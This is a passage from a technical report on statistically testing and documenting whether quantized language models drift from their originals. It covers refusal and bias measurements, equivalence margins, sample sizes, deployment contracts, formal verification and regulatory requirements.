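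The evidence for individual subjects was weaker. On Chinese prose, the 4-bit copy scored 0.16 points lower, with a 95% interval from −0.42 to +0.10, so the test showed neither a loss nor equivalence. The same was true of the hard maths and programming problems. Kaplan concludes that the 4-bit copy was indistinguishable from the original at 0.3 points in all five subjects, but the results support this for only three.

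### How the margin decides the outcome

The refusal example shows the opposite combination, a shift that is statistically significant but may still be small enough to accept. Whether it is depends entirely on the margin:

| Margin | Result for an interval of −2.9 to −0.7 |
|---|---|
| 5 points | Equivalent |
| 3 points | Equivalent, narrowly |
| 2 points | Undecided, because the interval crosses −2 |
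| 0.5 points | Too large a loss, because the whole interval is below −0.5 |

The data are the same in every row. Choosing the margin is a value judgement about how much extra harm is acceptable in return for a cheaper model. In the example, the original complied with 5% of harmful requests, so a 5-point margin would allow a variant to comply with twice as many. A developer might accept that for mild insults but not for instructions for making weapons. Converting the shift into a count can help. Among 10,000 similar requests, the variant would comply with about 180 more than the original, with an interval of about 70 to 290.

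The evaluator should choose the margin before seeing the variant's results. Otherwise, the evaluator may be tempted to choose 3 points after finding an interval that ends at −2.9.

If the result is undecided, a team can collect more data or try a different variant. If losses and gains continued at the same rates, the interval in the example would need about 28,000 prompts to fit inside a 2-point margin. Building and testing another 4-bit copy might be easier. But each unacceptable copy has up to a 5% chance of passing by luck, so the chance that at least one of ten such copies passes could be as high as 40%. A team that tries many copies should therefore retest the chosen one on new prompts.

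### Correcting for many tests

Testing many measures and slices also produces false alarms. If nothing has changed, 20 independent tests at the 5% level have a 64% chance of giving at least one significant result. The *Holm correction* limits this risk by multiplying the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one fewer, and so on. No corrected value may be lower than the one before it. When Kaya started Qwen2.5-3B's replies with "Sure, here is", the 4-bit copy's shift had a p-value of 0.047, which the correction raised to 0.14.

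The correction makes real damage harder to detect, so relying on it alone in a safety test is risky. Equivalence tests need no correction if a copy must pass on every slice, because a copy that is unacceptable on even one slice then has at most a 5% chance of passing overall. However, good copies may also fail. A copy with an 80% chance of passing on each of ten independent slices has only an 11% chance of passing on all ten. Each slice therefore needs enough prompts that a good copy is likely to pass.

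### How many prompts a test needs

*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports the smallest shift that a test can reliably detect. Kaplan built the method to find changes caused by fine-tuning, such as a greater willingness to comply with harmful requests, but the same calculation applies to compression.

The smallest shift that a test has an 80% chance of detecting is 2.8 standard errors. A result is significant at the 5% level if it is at least 1.96 standard errors from zero, but a true shift of exactly that size would produce a significant result only half the time. Adding 0.84 standard errors raises the chance to 80%. For a 90% chance, the true shift must be 16% larger than 2.8 standard errors.

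For small shifts in a paired test, the standard error is roughly $\sqrt{\text{churn}/n}$. The smallest detectable shift, in percentage points, is then about:

| Churn | 400 prompts | 1,000 prompts | 4,000 prompts | 10,000 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 2.8 | 1.8 | 0.9 | 0.6 |
| 10% | 4.4 | 2.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

Halving the detectable shift takes four times as many prompts. An evaluator can use the null variant's churn as an early estimate when planning the size of the main test, although a 4-bit copy will probably change more labels.

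If the true shift is zero, a test needs about $\text{churn} \times (2.93/m)^2$ prompts for an 80% chance of showing equivalence, where $m$ is the margin as a fraction. At 10% churn, that means about 340 prompts for a 5-point margin, 2,100 for a 2-point margin and 8,600 for a 1-point margin. The test needs more prompts if the variant has shifted a little.

Small safety tests can miss large changes. With 35 harmful requests, Kaplan could reliably detect only shifts of at least 11 to 23 points. The test of self-interested behaviour used 30 questions, each in six wordings, and could detect a shift of about 3 points for Qwen3.5-9B when the model reasoned before answering. With reasoning off, the model's answers varied more, and the smallest detectable shift rose to at least 6.5 points.

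A model tends to answer the six wordings of a question similarly, so they provide less information than six separate questions would. If answers to different wordings of a question have a correlation of 0.5, the 180 prompts carry about as much information as $180/(1 + 5 \times 0.5)$, or 51, independent ones. Kaplan therefore resampled whole questions when calculating intervals. Treating every prompt as independent would have made the intervals too narrow.

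A pass also applies only to the settings tested. With reasoning on, one of the fine-tuned models in Kaplan's experiments gave acceptable answers on self-interest almost as often as the comparison model. The difference was 1.2 points, but it rose to 30.4 points with reasoning off. Compression may not have the same effect, but an evaluator should test both settings if users can switch between them.

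### What zero failures can show

A test with no failures doesn't show that the failure rate is zero. If each prompt has an independent probability $p$ of causing a failure, the chance of seeing none in $n$ prompts is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives

$$p \approx \frac{3}{n},$$

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. Under this *rule of three*, no failures in 1,000 independent prompts still allows a failure rate of up to about 0.3% at 95% confidence. In a million similar requests, that would be 3,000 failures. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes 30,000 prompts without a failure.

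Errors by the judge weaken this result. If the judge catches only half of the harmful replies, finding none in 1,000 is still consistent with a true rate of up to about 0.6%. The limit also applies only to prompts drawn the same way as those in the test, so testing a thousand simple requests for dangerous help gives little evidence about how the model responds to jailbreaks.

### Writing limits into a contract

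Wu and Xu propose recording the limits and the response to each violation in a *kernel contract*. Here, a kernel is the program that runs the weights, so a contract can cover new serving software as well as quantization. Each clause specifies a measure, a limit, the slices it applies to and the severity of a violation.

Hard clauses apply without exception to every slice they name. For example, the average KL on each slice must not exceed 0.002. Soft clauses allow a certain share of inputs to exceed a limit, because occasional large differences are normal. The contract has three severity levels:

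- **L1:** the system logs the violation and carries on.
- **L2:** the team stops the rollout or sends the affected requests to a more precise version.
- **L3:** the system returns to the reference.

Contracts can also limit response times and memory use. Without such limits, a new version could pass the drift tests by giving up so much speed that it would not be worth deploying. Other clauses require records of the software, hardware and batch, so that engineers can replay a request and trace the cause of a violation.

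Wu and Xu tested a contract on seven ways of running Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. One soft clause limited how far a variant's token probabilities could differ from the reference's. A prompt exceeded the limit if the absolute log ratio of the two probabilities averaged more than 0.05, a relative difference of about 5%. The clause allowed at most 15% of the prompts in each slice to exceed this limit.

| Version | All prompts over the limit | Low-margin prompts over the limit | Decision |
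|---|---|---|---|
| FP16, vLLM | 0.0% | 0.0% | Release |
| FP16, Transformers | 0.0% | 0.0% | Log (too slow) |
| BF16, vLLM, batch of 50 | 9.4% | 27.4% | Guard |
| BF16, vLLM, batch of 1 | 11.2% | 32.3% | Guard |
| BF16, Transformers | 11.4% | 33.9% | Guard |
| FP8 weights | 46.8% | 90.3% | Fall back |
| BF16, eager attention | 57.2% | 93.5% | Fall back |

All three BF16 versions with fused attention failed this clause on the low-margin slice, but would have passed it on the full set of prompts. "Guard" means the system sends affected requests to the FP16 version.

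The contract compares point estimates with the limits and ignores sampling error. On long prompts, the batched vLLM version exceeded the 15% limit at 15.2%, or 12 of 79 prompts. It would have passed with 11, and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 25%. The contract would be more reliable if it specified the number of prompts and applied each limit to one end of the confidence interval.

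The limits are also better suited to changes in numerical settings than to heavy compression. Even llama.cpp's 6-bit copy of Llama 3 8B exceeded the mean KL limit of 0.002, so that limit would probably exclude most 6-bit and 4-bit copies, including many that perform well. A limit should be above the null variant's drift and low enough to exclude copies known to be bad.

The following contract is for a hypothetical 4-bit chat model. Its limits are illustrative, not recommendations.

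| Measure | Inputs | Illustrative limit | Type | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean TV from the BF16 reference | Every slice | At most 0.05 | Hard | L2 |
| TV above 0.2 | Every slice | At most 5% of prompts | Soft | L1 |
| Net shift in refusals | 1,000 harmful prompts | 90% interval within ±2 points | Hard | L3 |
| Refusals lost | The same 1,000 prompts | Upper 95% limit below 5% | Hard | L3 |
| Net shift in refusals | 1,000 harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones | 90% interval within ±3 points | Hard | L2 |
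| Change in accuracy | 4,000 questions from the intended use | 90% interval above −2 points | Hard | L2 |
| Newly wrong answers with at least 80% confidence | The same 4,000 questions | At most 1% of questions | Hard | L2 |
| Replies that loop or never stop | All generated replies | At most 0.5% | Hard | L3 |
| Time to first token | Live traffic | Over 2 seconds for at most 5% of requests | Soft | L1 |
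| Logit difference when replaying the same batch | 100 stored requests | At most 0.000001 | Hard | L3 |

The variant in the worked example would meet the limit on lost refusals, because 30 in 1,000 gives an upper bound of about 4%. But it would fail the limit on the net shift, because the interval for that shift extends to −2.9 points. This is an L3 violation, so the team would keep the reference in service. If the contract allowed a net shift of 5 points, the variant would pass both clauses.

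### Releasing in stages

An offline test can't reproduce every prompt length, batch size and user, so Wu and Xu divide the release into four stages:

1. **Offline check.** The team tests the variant on a fixed set of prompts, divided into slices.
2. **Shadow traffic.** The system copies live requests to the variant and records its replies, but users still receive the reference's replies.
3. **Canary.** The variant answers a small share of live requests, and engineers can replay any suspicious ones on the reference.
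4. **Full release.** The variant answers all requests, and the system continues to compare a sample with the reference.

During the canary stage, a health score tracks the clause closest to its limit. The score is one minus the largest ratio of a measured value to its limit. If a contract allows 2% of top tokens to change and 1.5% have changed, that clause's ratio is 0.75 and its score is 0.25. A negative score means the variant has broken a clause. As the score falls, the system can move traffic to the guarded route or the reference.

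Staged release works best for common failures. If a failure affects one request in 10,000, a canary release needs about 30,000 requests for a 95% chance of showing the failure at least once, and someone still has to notice it. Harmful requests may be much rarer in live traffic than in a safety test, so the main refusal tests belong in the offline stage, before any user can receive a harmful reply.

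### Turning drift into a recommendation

Liao, Xi and colleagues (2026), in *VRMaaS*, convert drift figures directly into recommendations. Their service runs reward models, which score a language model's replies, often for use in training. It attaches a cryptographic proof to each score, which requires running the model in rounded fixed-point arithmetic. To see whether the rounding matters, they compare the rounded model with the ordinary one on 200 pairs of replies and apply these limits:

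| Recommendation | Same reply preferred | Mean error in score | 95th percentile of error | $R^2$ between scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | At least 97% | At most 0.50 | At most 2.00 | At least 0.95 |
| Warn | At least 93.5% | At most 2.00 | At most 5.00 | No limit |
| Retune | Any other result | | | |

$R^2$ measures how closely the two sets of scores follow each other, with 1 for a perfect match. For inputs of 1,024 tokens, the 8-billion-weight model preferred the same reply in 94% of pairs, enough for a warning. But its mean error was 2.33 and its 95th-percentile error was 7.33, so the recommendation was to retune it with finer rounding. At 128 tokens, the mean error was 0.11, so a recommendation for short inputs would not hold for long ones.

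Liao and colleagues leave the choice of limits to whoever deploys the model, and there are two reasons not to copy theirs. The 93.5% limit equals the lowest agreement in their 12 tests, so none of the configurations they tested could fail it. The samples are also too small to separate "accept" from "warn" reliably. Agreement on 195 of 200 pairs is 97.5%, but its 95% interval runs from about 94% to 99%.

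### What sampling can't prove

Tests on a sample of prompts estimate how often a variant fails on similar prompts, but they can't rule out that some prompt will make it fail badly. An attacker searches for prompts that cause failures, and a failure too rare to appear in 30,000 random prompts may be easy to find this way. Checking every prompt is impossible, because a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens allows more than $10^{51}$ sequences of just ten tokens.

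*Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined region. *QEBVerif* (Zhang, Song and Sun, 2022) proves limits on the difference between the outputs of a network and its quantized copy. The region might contain every version of an image in which each pixel's brightness differs from the original by at most one step. For a 784-pixel image, the region contains up to $3^{784}$ inputs, far too many to test one by one.

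Calculating each network's output range separately would give very loose limits on the difference between their outputs. Suppose that over some region the original's output ranges from 2 to 5 and the copy's from 2.1 to 5.1. Subtracting the ranges allows a difference of up to 3.1, even if the copy's output is exactly 0.1 higher on every input. *QEBVerif* avoids this by tracking the range of the difference itself from layer to layer. If the resulting limit is too loose to prove the claim, the tool translates both networks into equations and inequalities, which an optimization program can solve exactly. This either proves the claim or finds an input that violates it.

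Zhang and colleagues tested the method on networks for avoiding aircraft collisions and recognising handwritten digits, with 310 to 4,890 neurons and 4-bit to 10-bit rounding. By comparison, the output layer of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct alone produces 152,064 logits. For classifiers, the proof limits only the change in the output for the originally predicted class, so another class's output could still rise above it and change the prediction.

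In *Revisiting Differential Verification*, Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024) show that proving two networks always choose the same class is coNP-complete for networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero. No known method solves every such problem efficiently, so the time required can grow exponentially with the size of the network. They also found that tracking differences between the networks, which helps to prove limits on numerical changes, doesn't help with this problem in general.

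Their alternative is to require agreement only where the original network is confident. This makes proofs possible over much larger regions, and on this task their tool proved or disproved over four times as many claims as a leading general-purpose verifier. This requirement doesn't cover low-confidence inputs, where compression is most likely to change the decision, so those still need ordinary tests.

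Another way to save work is to reuse parts of a proof about the original network. *MUC-G4* (2025) reports that reuse worked better for quantized copies than for pruned ones, because quantization mostly kept the same neurons active. Running time was still a limitation.

For language models, general worst-case limits on error are usually too loose to be useful. *Do We Need the Largest LLMs for Every Clinical Decision?* (2026) explains that these limits are calculated by multiplying together the most that each block of the network could amplify an error. If each of 32 blocks could double an error, the combined factor would be over four billion, even if real inputs never came close to it.

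Some work on language models therefore proves narrower claims:

- *BlockCert* (2025) limits the error from replacing blocks of TinyLlama, which has 1.1 billion weights, with extracted copies. It relies on errors measured on sample prompts and on assumptions about how errors grow, and it explicitly offers no guarantee for all inputs.
- *Behavioral Capacity Certificates for Quantized Language Models* (2026) identifies weights in the output layers of GPT-2 and OLMoE that a developer can remove or reverse in sign without changing any prediction on a declared set of inputs. The guarantee doesn't extend to other inputs.
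- *Runtime-Certified Bounded-Error Quantized Attention* (2026) calculates a limit on the error from a compressed cache at each generation step. If the limit is too high, the system uses the full-precision values, which it keeps in ordinary memory.

The cache method comes closest of these to a practical safeguard for a deployed language model, because it checks each request as it arrives. However, it limits only the error in the attention output, and a small error there can still change which token the model picks when two candidates are nearly tied.

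## Reporting aggressive compression settings

People who download a compressed model, or use one through a hosting company, usually have only a written report to judge it by. The report matters most for an aggressive setting, one at or beyond the bend in the model's damage curve. It should also include results for less compressed copies of the same model, because a reader can't see a bend from a single point.

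### What the report has to contain

A reader needs to know whether the results apply to the copy they plan to use, and how risky using it would be.

| Part | What to give |
|---|---|
| File | Hash, compression method and software version, tuning text, measured bits per weight |
| How it ran | Engine, attention code, arithmetic precision, cache format, batch size, GPU, chat template, sampling and reasoning settings |
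| Reference | The same details for the network used as the standard |
| Test text | Each collection, its size and any overlap with the tuning text |
| Drift | Mean TV, a high percentile of TV and token flips, for each slice and for a null variant |
| Answers | Right answers lost and gained |
| Confidence | Newly wrong answers above the confidence threshold that the product uses |
| Safety | Refusals lost and gained on harmful and harmless prompts, bias in open-ended answers and broken replies, all with intervals and the judge's error rates |
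| Untested uses | Languages, input lengths, tools and attacks that the tests left out |
| Decision | Who approved which copy for which use, under which limits, and what would reopen the decision |

Total variation belongs in the drift row because readers can compare it across reports more safely than KL.

A hash is a short fingerprint computed from a file's contents. Felicio used SHA-256 hashes to confirm that a copy of Llama 3 from a public mirror had the same weights as the official release. But Ferrara points out that byte-identical files, which have the same hash, can still run at different precisions depending on the serving software, so a report needs to identify both the file and how the software ran it.

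The compression method matters because copies labeled only by bit width can come from different models. In one of Ferrara's bias tests, the "one-bit" copy was a separate network that used very low precision throughout, whereas the copies with higher bit widths came from ordinary rounding. A reader who saw only the bit widths would assume that the one-bit copy came from more aggressive rounding.

### Labels and measured size

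Ferrara calculated the true bits per weight by dividing the total size of the stored weights by the number of weights. The last two columns compare the reduction from 16 bits implied by each label with the actual reduction.

| Model and label | Measured bits per weight | Implied shrinkage | Real shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B, "4-bit" | 5.235 | 4 times | 3.1 times |
| Qwen3.6-27B, "2-bit" | 2.789 | 8 times | 5.7 times |
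| Qwen3.6-27B, "1-bit" | 1.128 | 16 times | 14.2 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, "4-bit" | 4.901 | 4 times | 3.3 times |
| Gemma-4-31B, "2-bit" | 2.220 | 8 times | 7.2 times |

The measured files hold 11% to 40% more bits than their labels suggest, so the labels overstate compression. In the August 2026 article *The Model You Audit Is Not the Model You Ship*, Ferrara instead writes that labels understate compression by a factor of 3 to 14, but those figures match the total shrinkage from 16 bits, not the gap between label and file.

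The real gap is much smaller, but it can still mislead. A developer who reads that a "2-bit" model passed its tests might build another copy at exactly 2 bits, which would be far more compressed than the one tested. An average also doesn't show how bits per weight vary within a file. In the "2-bit" Qwen copy, the feed-forward layers use 2.14 bits per weight, the attention layers 3.55 and the output layer 4.53. A full report would list these figures separately.

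### A specimen report

The specimen below describes an invented chat model, Example-9B. Every number in it is illustrative, including the hashes and limits.

The reference is the 16-bit model run at a batch size of 1, and the null variant is the same file run at a batch size of 16. All versions ran on the same engine and GPU. The team measured drift on 50,000 tokens of customer-support chats that the reference had generated, none of which appeared in the tuning text. Changes are in percentage points, with 90% intervals. Before testing, the team set limits of 2 points for accuracy and 3 points for each safety rate.

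| Measure (all values illustrative) | Null | 8-bit | 4-bit | 2-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHA-256, shortened | 51c0…e7 | a94f…20 | 07bd…9c | e318…5a |
| Method | None | Plain rounding | GPTQ, tuned on web text | GPTQ, tuned on web text |
| Measured bits per weight | 16.0 | 8.5 | 4.9 | 2.8 |
| Mean TV | 0.008 | 0.014 | 0.058 | 0.26 |
| 99th percentile of TV | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.95 |
| Token flips | 0.8% | 1.4% | 6.0% | 27% |
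| Right answers lost / gained, 4,000 questions | 26 / 26 | 42 / 38 | 190 / 150 | 900 / 260 |
| Change in accuracy | 0.0 (−0.3 to +0.3) | −0.1 (−0.5 to +0.3) | −1.0 (−1.8 to −0.2) | −16.0 (−17.3 to −14.7) |
| Newly wrong answers with at least 80% confidence | 2 | 4 | 31 | 210 |
| Refusals lost / gained, 2,000 harmful prompts | 8 / 8 | 11 / 9 | 52 / 24 | 610 / 20 |
| Change in refusals of harmful prompts | 0.0 (−0.3 to +0.3) | −0.1 (−0.5 to +0.3) | −1.4 (−2.1 to −0.7) | −29.5 (−31.3 to −27.7) |
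| Change in refusals of 1,000 harmless prompts | 0.0 (−0.5 to +0.5) | +0.1 (−0.4 to +0.6) | +0.9 (−0.2 to +2.0) | +3.5 (+1.5 to +5.5) |
| Change in stereotyped answers, 1,000 open requests | −0.1 (−1.5 to +1.3) | +0.2 (−1.3 to +1.7) | +1.8 (−0.4 to +4.0) | +10.0 (+7.3 to +12.7) |
| Replies that loop or never stop, of 4,000 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 260 |
| Decision | – | Approved for the uses tested | Approved for product questions, not for open-ended advice about people | Not for unsupervised use |

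An AI judge labelled the replies, and people then checked 300 labelled replies from each version. They found that the judge made 12 to 15 errors per version at 16, 8 and 4 bits, and 41 at 2 bits. The tests covered single messages in English and German. The team did not test other languages, inputs over 8,000 tokens, tool use or determined attacks. The product's safety lead approved the decisions, which must be reviewed again if the file, engine or cache format changes.

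The 2-bit setting is aggressive by the definition above. Going from 4 bits to 2 makes the rounding steps about 5 times as wide, but the number of lost refusals grows almost 12-fold. This faster growth could already start at 3 bits, which the team did not test.

### How the wording follows from the measurements

Each conclusion in the specimen depends on where an interval lies relative to zero and to the limit.

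| Wording | What supports it | Illustrative case |
|---|---|---|
| No detected change in refusals | The interval includes zero | 8-bit: −0.5 to +0.3 |
| No change in refusals larger than 3 points | The whole interval is inside the limit | 8-bit: −0.5 to +0.3 |
| Fewer refusals, but within the limit | The interval excludes zero and stays inside the limit | 4-bit: −2.1 to −0.7 |
| Effect on stereotypes not established | The interval crosses the limit | 4-bit: −0.4 to +4.0 |
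| Unacceptable loss of refusals | The whole interval is beyond the limit | 2-bit: −31.3 to −27.7 |
| Not for unsupervised use | Losses are beyond the limit and automatic checks would miss many failures | 2-bit: 610 lost refusals and 210 confident new errors |

A report of "no detected change" needs to name the behaviour tested. The 8-bit copy's mean TV is nearly twice the null variant's, so the team detected a change in its probabilities but not in its refusals. "No change" would be too strong even for a mild setting. For example, 8-bit rounding moved perplexity by less than 0.2% in all three of Rath and Maliakkal's models, but their bias test found a few newly stereotyped answers that perplexity alone couldn't have revealed.

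"Not for unsupervised use" means that a person must check every reply before anyone acts on it. Sending only low-confidence answers to a reviewer wouldn't be enough for the 2-bit copy, because 210 of its newly wrong answers would pass an 80% confidence threshold. If reviewers couldn't reliably spot the errors, the right wording would be "do not use".

None of the 16 copies in llama.cpp's 8-, 6- and 5-bit formats failed Kadadekar's checks, but Kadadekar still recommends reviewing such copies and doesn't declare the formats safe. The checks rejected one of six 4-bit and three of six 2-bit llama.cpp copies, four of five AWQ copies and five of six GPTQ copies. A format with a good record is a sensible place to start, but each new copy still needs to be checked.

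### Does an evaluation cover a different copy?

Ferrara argues that an evaluation is valid only for the artifact on which someone ran it. Laws increasingly rely on model evaluations, but "the model" may be a full-precision network in the laboratory and a much smaller file in the product. A certificate that omits the precision may therefore describe something that no user has. Ferrara makes three proposals:

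- Evaluators should record the precision and configuration of the artifact they tested.
- Developers should test quantized copies again for bias in open-ended answers, even if the copies pass short tests of refusal and multiple-choice bias.
- Any test suite used for certification should include long, open-ended answers in more than one language.

Recording the configuration is easy to justify because it takes almost no effort and lets readers see when a result doesn't apply. Open-ended tests are also worth running, because short tests can miss stereotypes in longer answers. Ferrara's results give some support to multilingual testing. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, stereotype rates rose under compression in Russian, Japanese and Chinese but stayed flat in English and German.

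Ferrara's principle is too strict if taken literally. Changing the batch size can change a model's output, so every server setting would need a new evaluation. A more workable version would apply an earlier result to a new configuration only to the extent that measurements show the two configurations behave alike. This would still rule out the common practice of assuming that the original's safety results apply to a copy.

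Ferrara also doubts that better compression alone will solve the problem. Developers choose tuning text to preserve ability, and that text contains little information about avoiding bias. This is plausible, but Ferrara did not test whether different tuning text would help. He also advises against laws that require one fix, because a fix that works for one model family may fail for another.

### The cost of testing every copy

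The obvious objection is that testing every configuration takes too much work. A developer who publishes six compressed files and supports three engines and two cache formats would have 36 configurations. The safety tests in the specimen need 4,000 replies per configuration, or 144,000 in total, and people would have to check 10,800 of them by hand. Small teams that compress other people's models for free couldn't do this.

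A tiered scheme would match the amount of testing to what changed:

| What changed | What to test | What carries over |
|---|---|---|
| Server settings, with the same file | Drift on ordinary and safety prompts, compared with a null variant | Earlier results, if drift stays within the null variant's range |
| New file at a mild setting | Drift, main tasks, and refusals on several hundred harmful and harmless prompts | Results of longer tests, if the shorter ones find no problem |
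| New file at about 4 bits or below, or a new method or tuning text | All task and safety tests | The test design and the reference's results |
| Setting at or beyond the bend, or a high-stakes use | All tests, deliberate attacks and a human reading of replies | The test design and the reference's results |

Any new file should get at least a short refusal test, however low its drift, because refusals can shift even when the likelihood of ordinary replies barely changes. But a test with a few hundred prompts will reliably detect only fairly large shifts.

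Developers can also use a screen, such as Kadadekar's check for changes in refusal wording, to decide which copies get the full tests. A simpler version that measured only how varied the refusal openings were would have flagged the same number of copies but missed one of the ten suspect ones. A developer could estimate how much a tiered scheme misses by running the full tests on a random sample of the copies that would otherwise get only short tests.

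### What current rules require

The EU's rules for general-purpose AI models took effect on 2 August 2025, and the European Commission could enforce them from 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Developers can show compliance by following the voluntary *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) or in another way. Samwald, Bengio, Schaake and colleagues chaired the working groups behind the code's safety and security chapter, which applies only to models with systemic risk, meaning large-scale risk from the most capable models.

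The chapter never mentions quantization or compression, but several of its provisions could cover a compressed copy. Developers must describe the versions they release or use, including differences in risk, and report how evaluation results compare across versions. The glossary's definition of "the model" includes widely used versions, so these provisions could apply to a popular 4-bit copy even if it isn't the most capable version. If a deliberate change materially undermines the developer's safety case, the developer must update the risk report before releasing that change. A developer that doesn't test the compressed copy well enough could miss such a change.

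The exemption for models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed is poorly suited to compression. A developer can use it if the model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, faces no materially different risk scenario, and has no known differences that could foreseeably raise the risk. Compression usually lowers scores, so a damaged copy would easily meet the benchmark condition. A copy that no longer refuses harmful requests should fail the condition on known differences, but a developer who never tested refusals might not know about the change. Published evidence of such losses makes it harder to argue that the risk was unforeseeable.

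Two of the code's other requirements would improve any report on compression. Developers must include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and they must describe foreseeable conditions under which their safety case would no longer hold.

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires a public transparency report for the deployment of a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as quoted in Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). The report is due before deployment, according to the California Legislature's analysis of the bill. The law firm ZwillGen notes that SB 53 leaves out the annual third-party audits that an earlier bill would have required.

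That condition doesn't mention compression. A developer could argue that rounding the weights leaves the model substantially the same, while a critic could point to a copy that lost most of its refusals. The law's narrow definition of catastrophic risk also covers only incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, so Ferrara's stereotyped answers would fall outside it.

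Aviation guidance deals with the technical problem much more directly. EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, covers the step from a trained network to the version installed in an aircraft or ground system in its concept paper on machine learning. A company applying for approval should:

1. Set tolerances for the difference between the two versions' outputs.
2. Identify every transformation after training, along with the software and hardware that perform it, and validate its effect on behaviour.
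3. List the properties that must survive, and verify that no transformation has harmed them.
4. Test the installed version on the test data and explain any difference in performance.

According to the paper, developers may choose the arithmetic at this stage as an optimisation, such as a fixed-point format, provided that behaviour stays within the tolerances. If a change affects behaviour, they return to the earlier stage of verifying the trained model. Heavy quantization would probably require this.

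EASA also describes a form of tiering. When a company moves an approved network to a new computing platform, it repeats all the checks on the installed version, including those for stability and robustness, but it can reuse most of the earlier evidence about data and training. The same approach would suit compressed language models, because compression doesn't invalidate records of how the developer trained the original.

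This guidance isn't yet a detailed regulation. EASA has since proposed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. *EASA's first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open*, from Avionics and Testing Innovations, reports that a second proposal would apply them to particular areas of aviation.

### What developers and hosts publish

Fireworks AI's *How Fireworks evaluates quantization precisely and interpretably* gives an unusually detailed account of a hosting company's method. The company wrote it around the release of Llama 3.1, so it is an early example. Fireworks AI generated text with the 16-bit model and measured KL on that text at four levels of quantization, along with accuracy on MMLU:

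| Version of Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU accuracy | KL on generated text |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model, compared with itself | 67.6% | 0.000001 |
| Most feed-forward layers quantized | 67.5% | 0.0029 |
| Remaining feed-forward layers and attention inputs added | 67.7% | 0.0054 |
| Cache added | 66.5% | 0.0077 |
| Attention during prompt reading added | 66.1% | 0.0080 |

Fireworks AI includes a reference and a null comparison and clearly describes each level, which is more informative than a label such as "8-bit". The company says that a KL below 0.007 generally gives a high-quality deployment, a standard the two most heavily quantized versions would not meet. But it doesn't say which level its public service uses, and it reports no safety tests, intervals or percentiles of drift.

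Fireworks AI tells customers that they are best placed to assess quality, since the effects of quantization vary by use case. This is reasonable for ordinary tasks, and the company helps by giving customers access to log-probabilities. Customers are less able to assess rare safety failures, because few have thousands of harmful prompts or a judge they have checked.

Newer disclosures, such as Together AI's notes on DeepSeek-V4's original formats and Moonshot AI's tool for checking deployments, fill some of the gaps. But the comparisons by Artificial Analysis and Red Hat measured ability, not safety. Ferrara observes that reports on aggressively quantized models also tend to document abilities and give less information about safety or bias.

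### Who made the copy and who is responsible for it

One company may train a model, another compress it, a third host it and a fourth build it into a product. A report should name who did each job, who tested the compressed version and who approved it. Otherwise, readers may assume that the original developer endorses a compressed version it has never seen.

The rules above place their main duties on the developer of the original model. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* encourages developers to cooperate with companies that modify their models, and requires them to tell those companies how to report serious incidents. It doesn't specify who must test a compressed copy that someone else publishes.

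The original developer can publish the original model's results and the prompts, which saves everyone else work. Whoever compresses the model can measure drift and refusals on the exact compressed file. The company that offers it to users has to make the final check, because only that company knows which engine, cache format and instructions its product uses. That company also decides whether to release the compressed model, so the report should name it alongside the decision, even if others supplied all the evidence.
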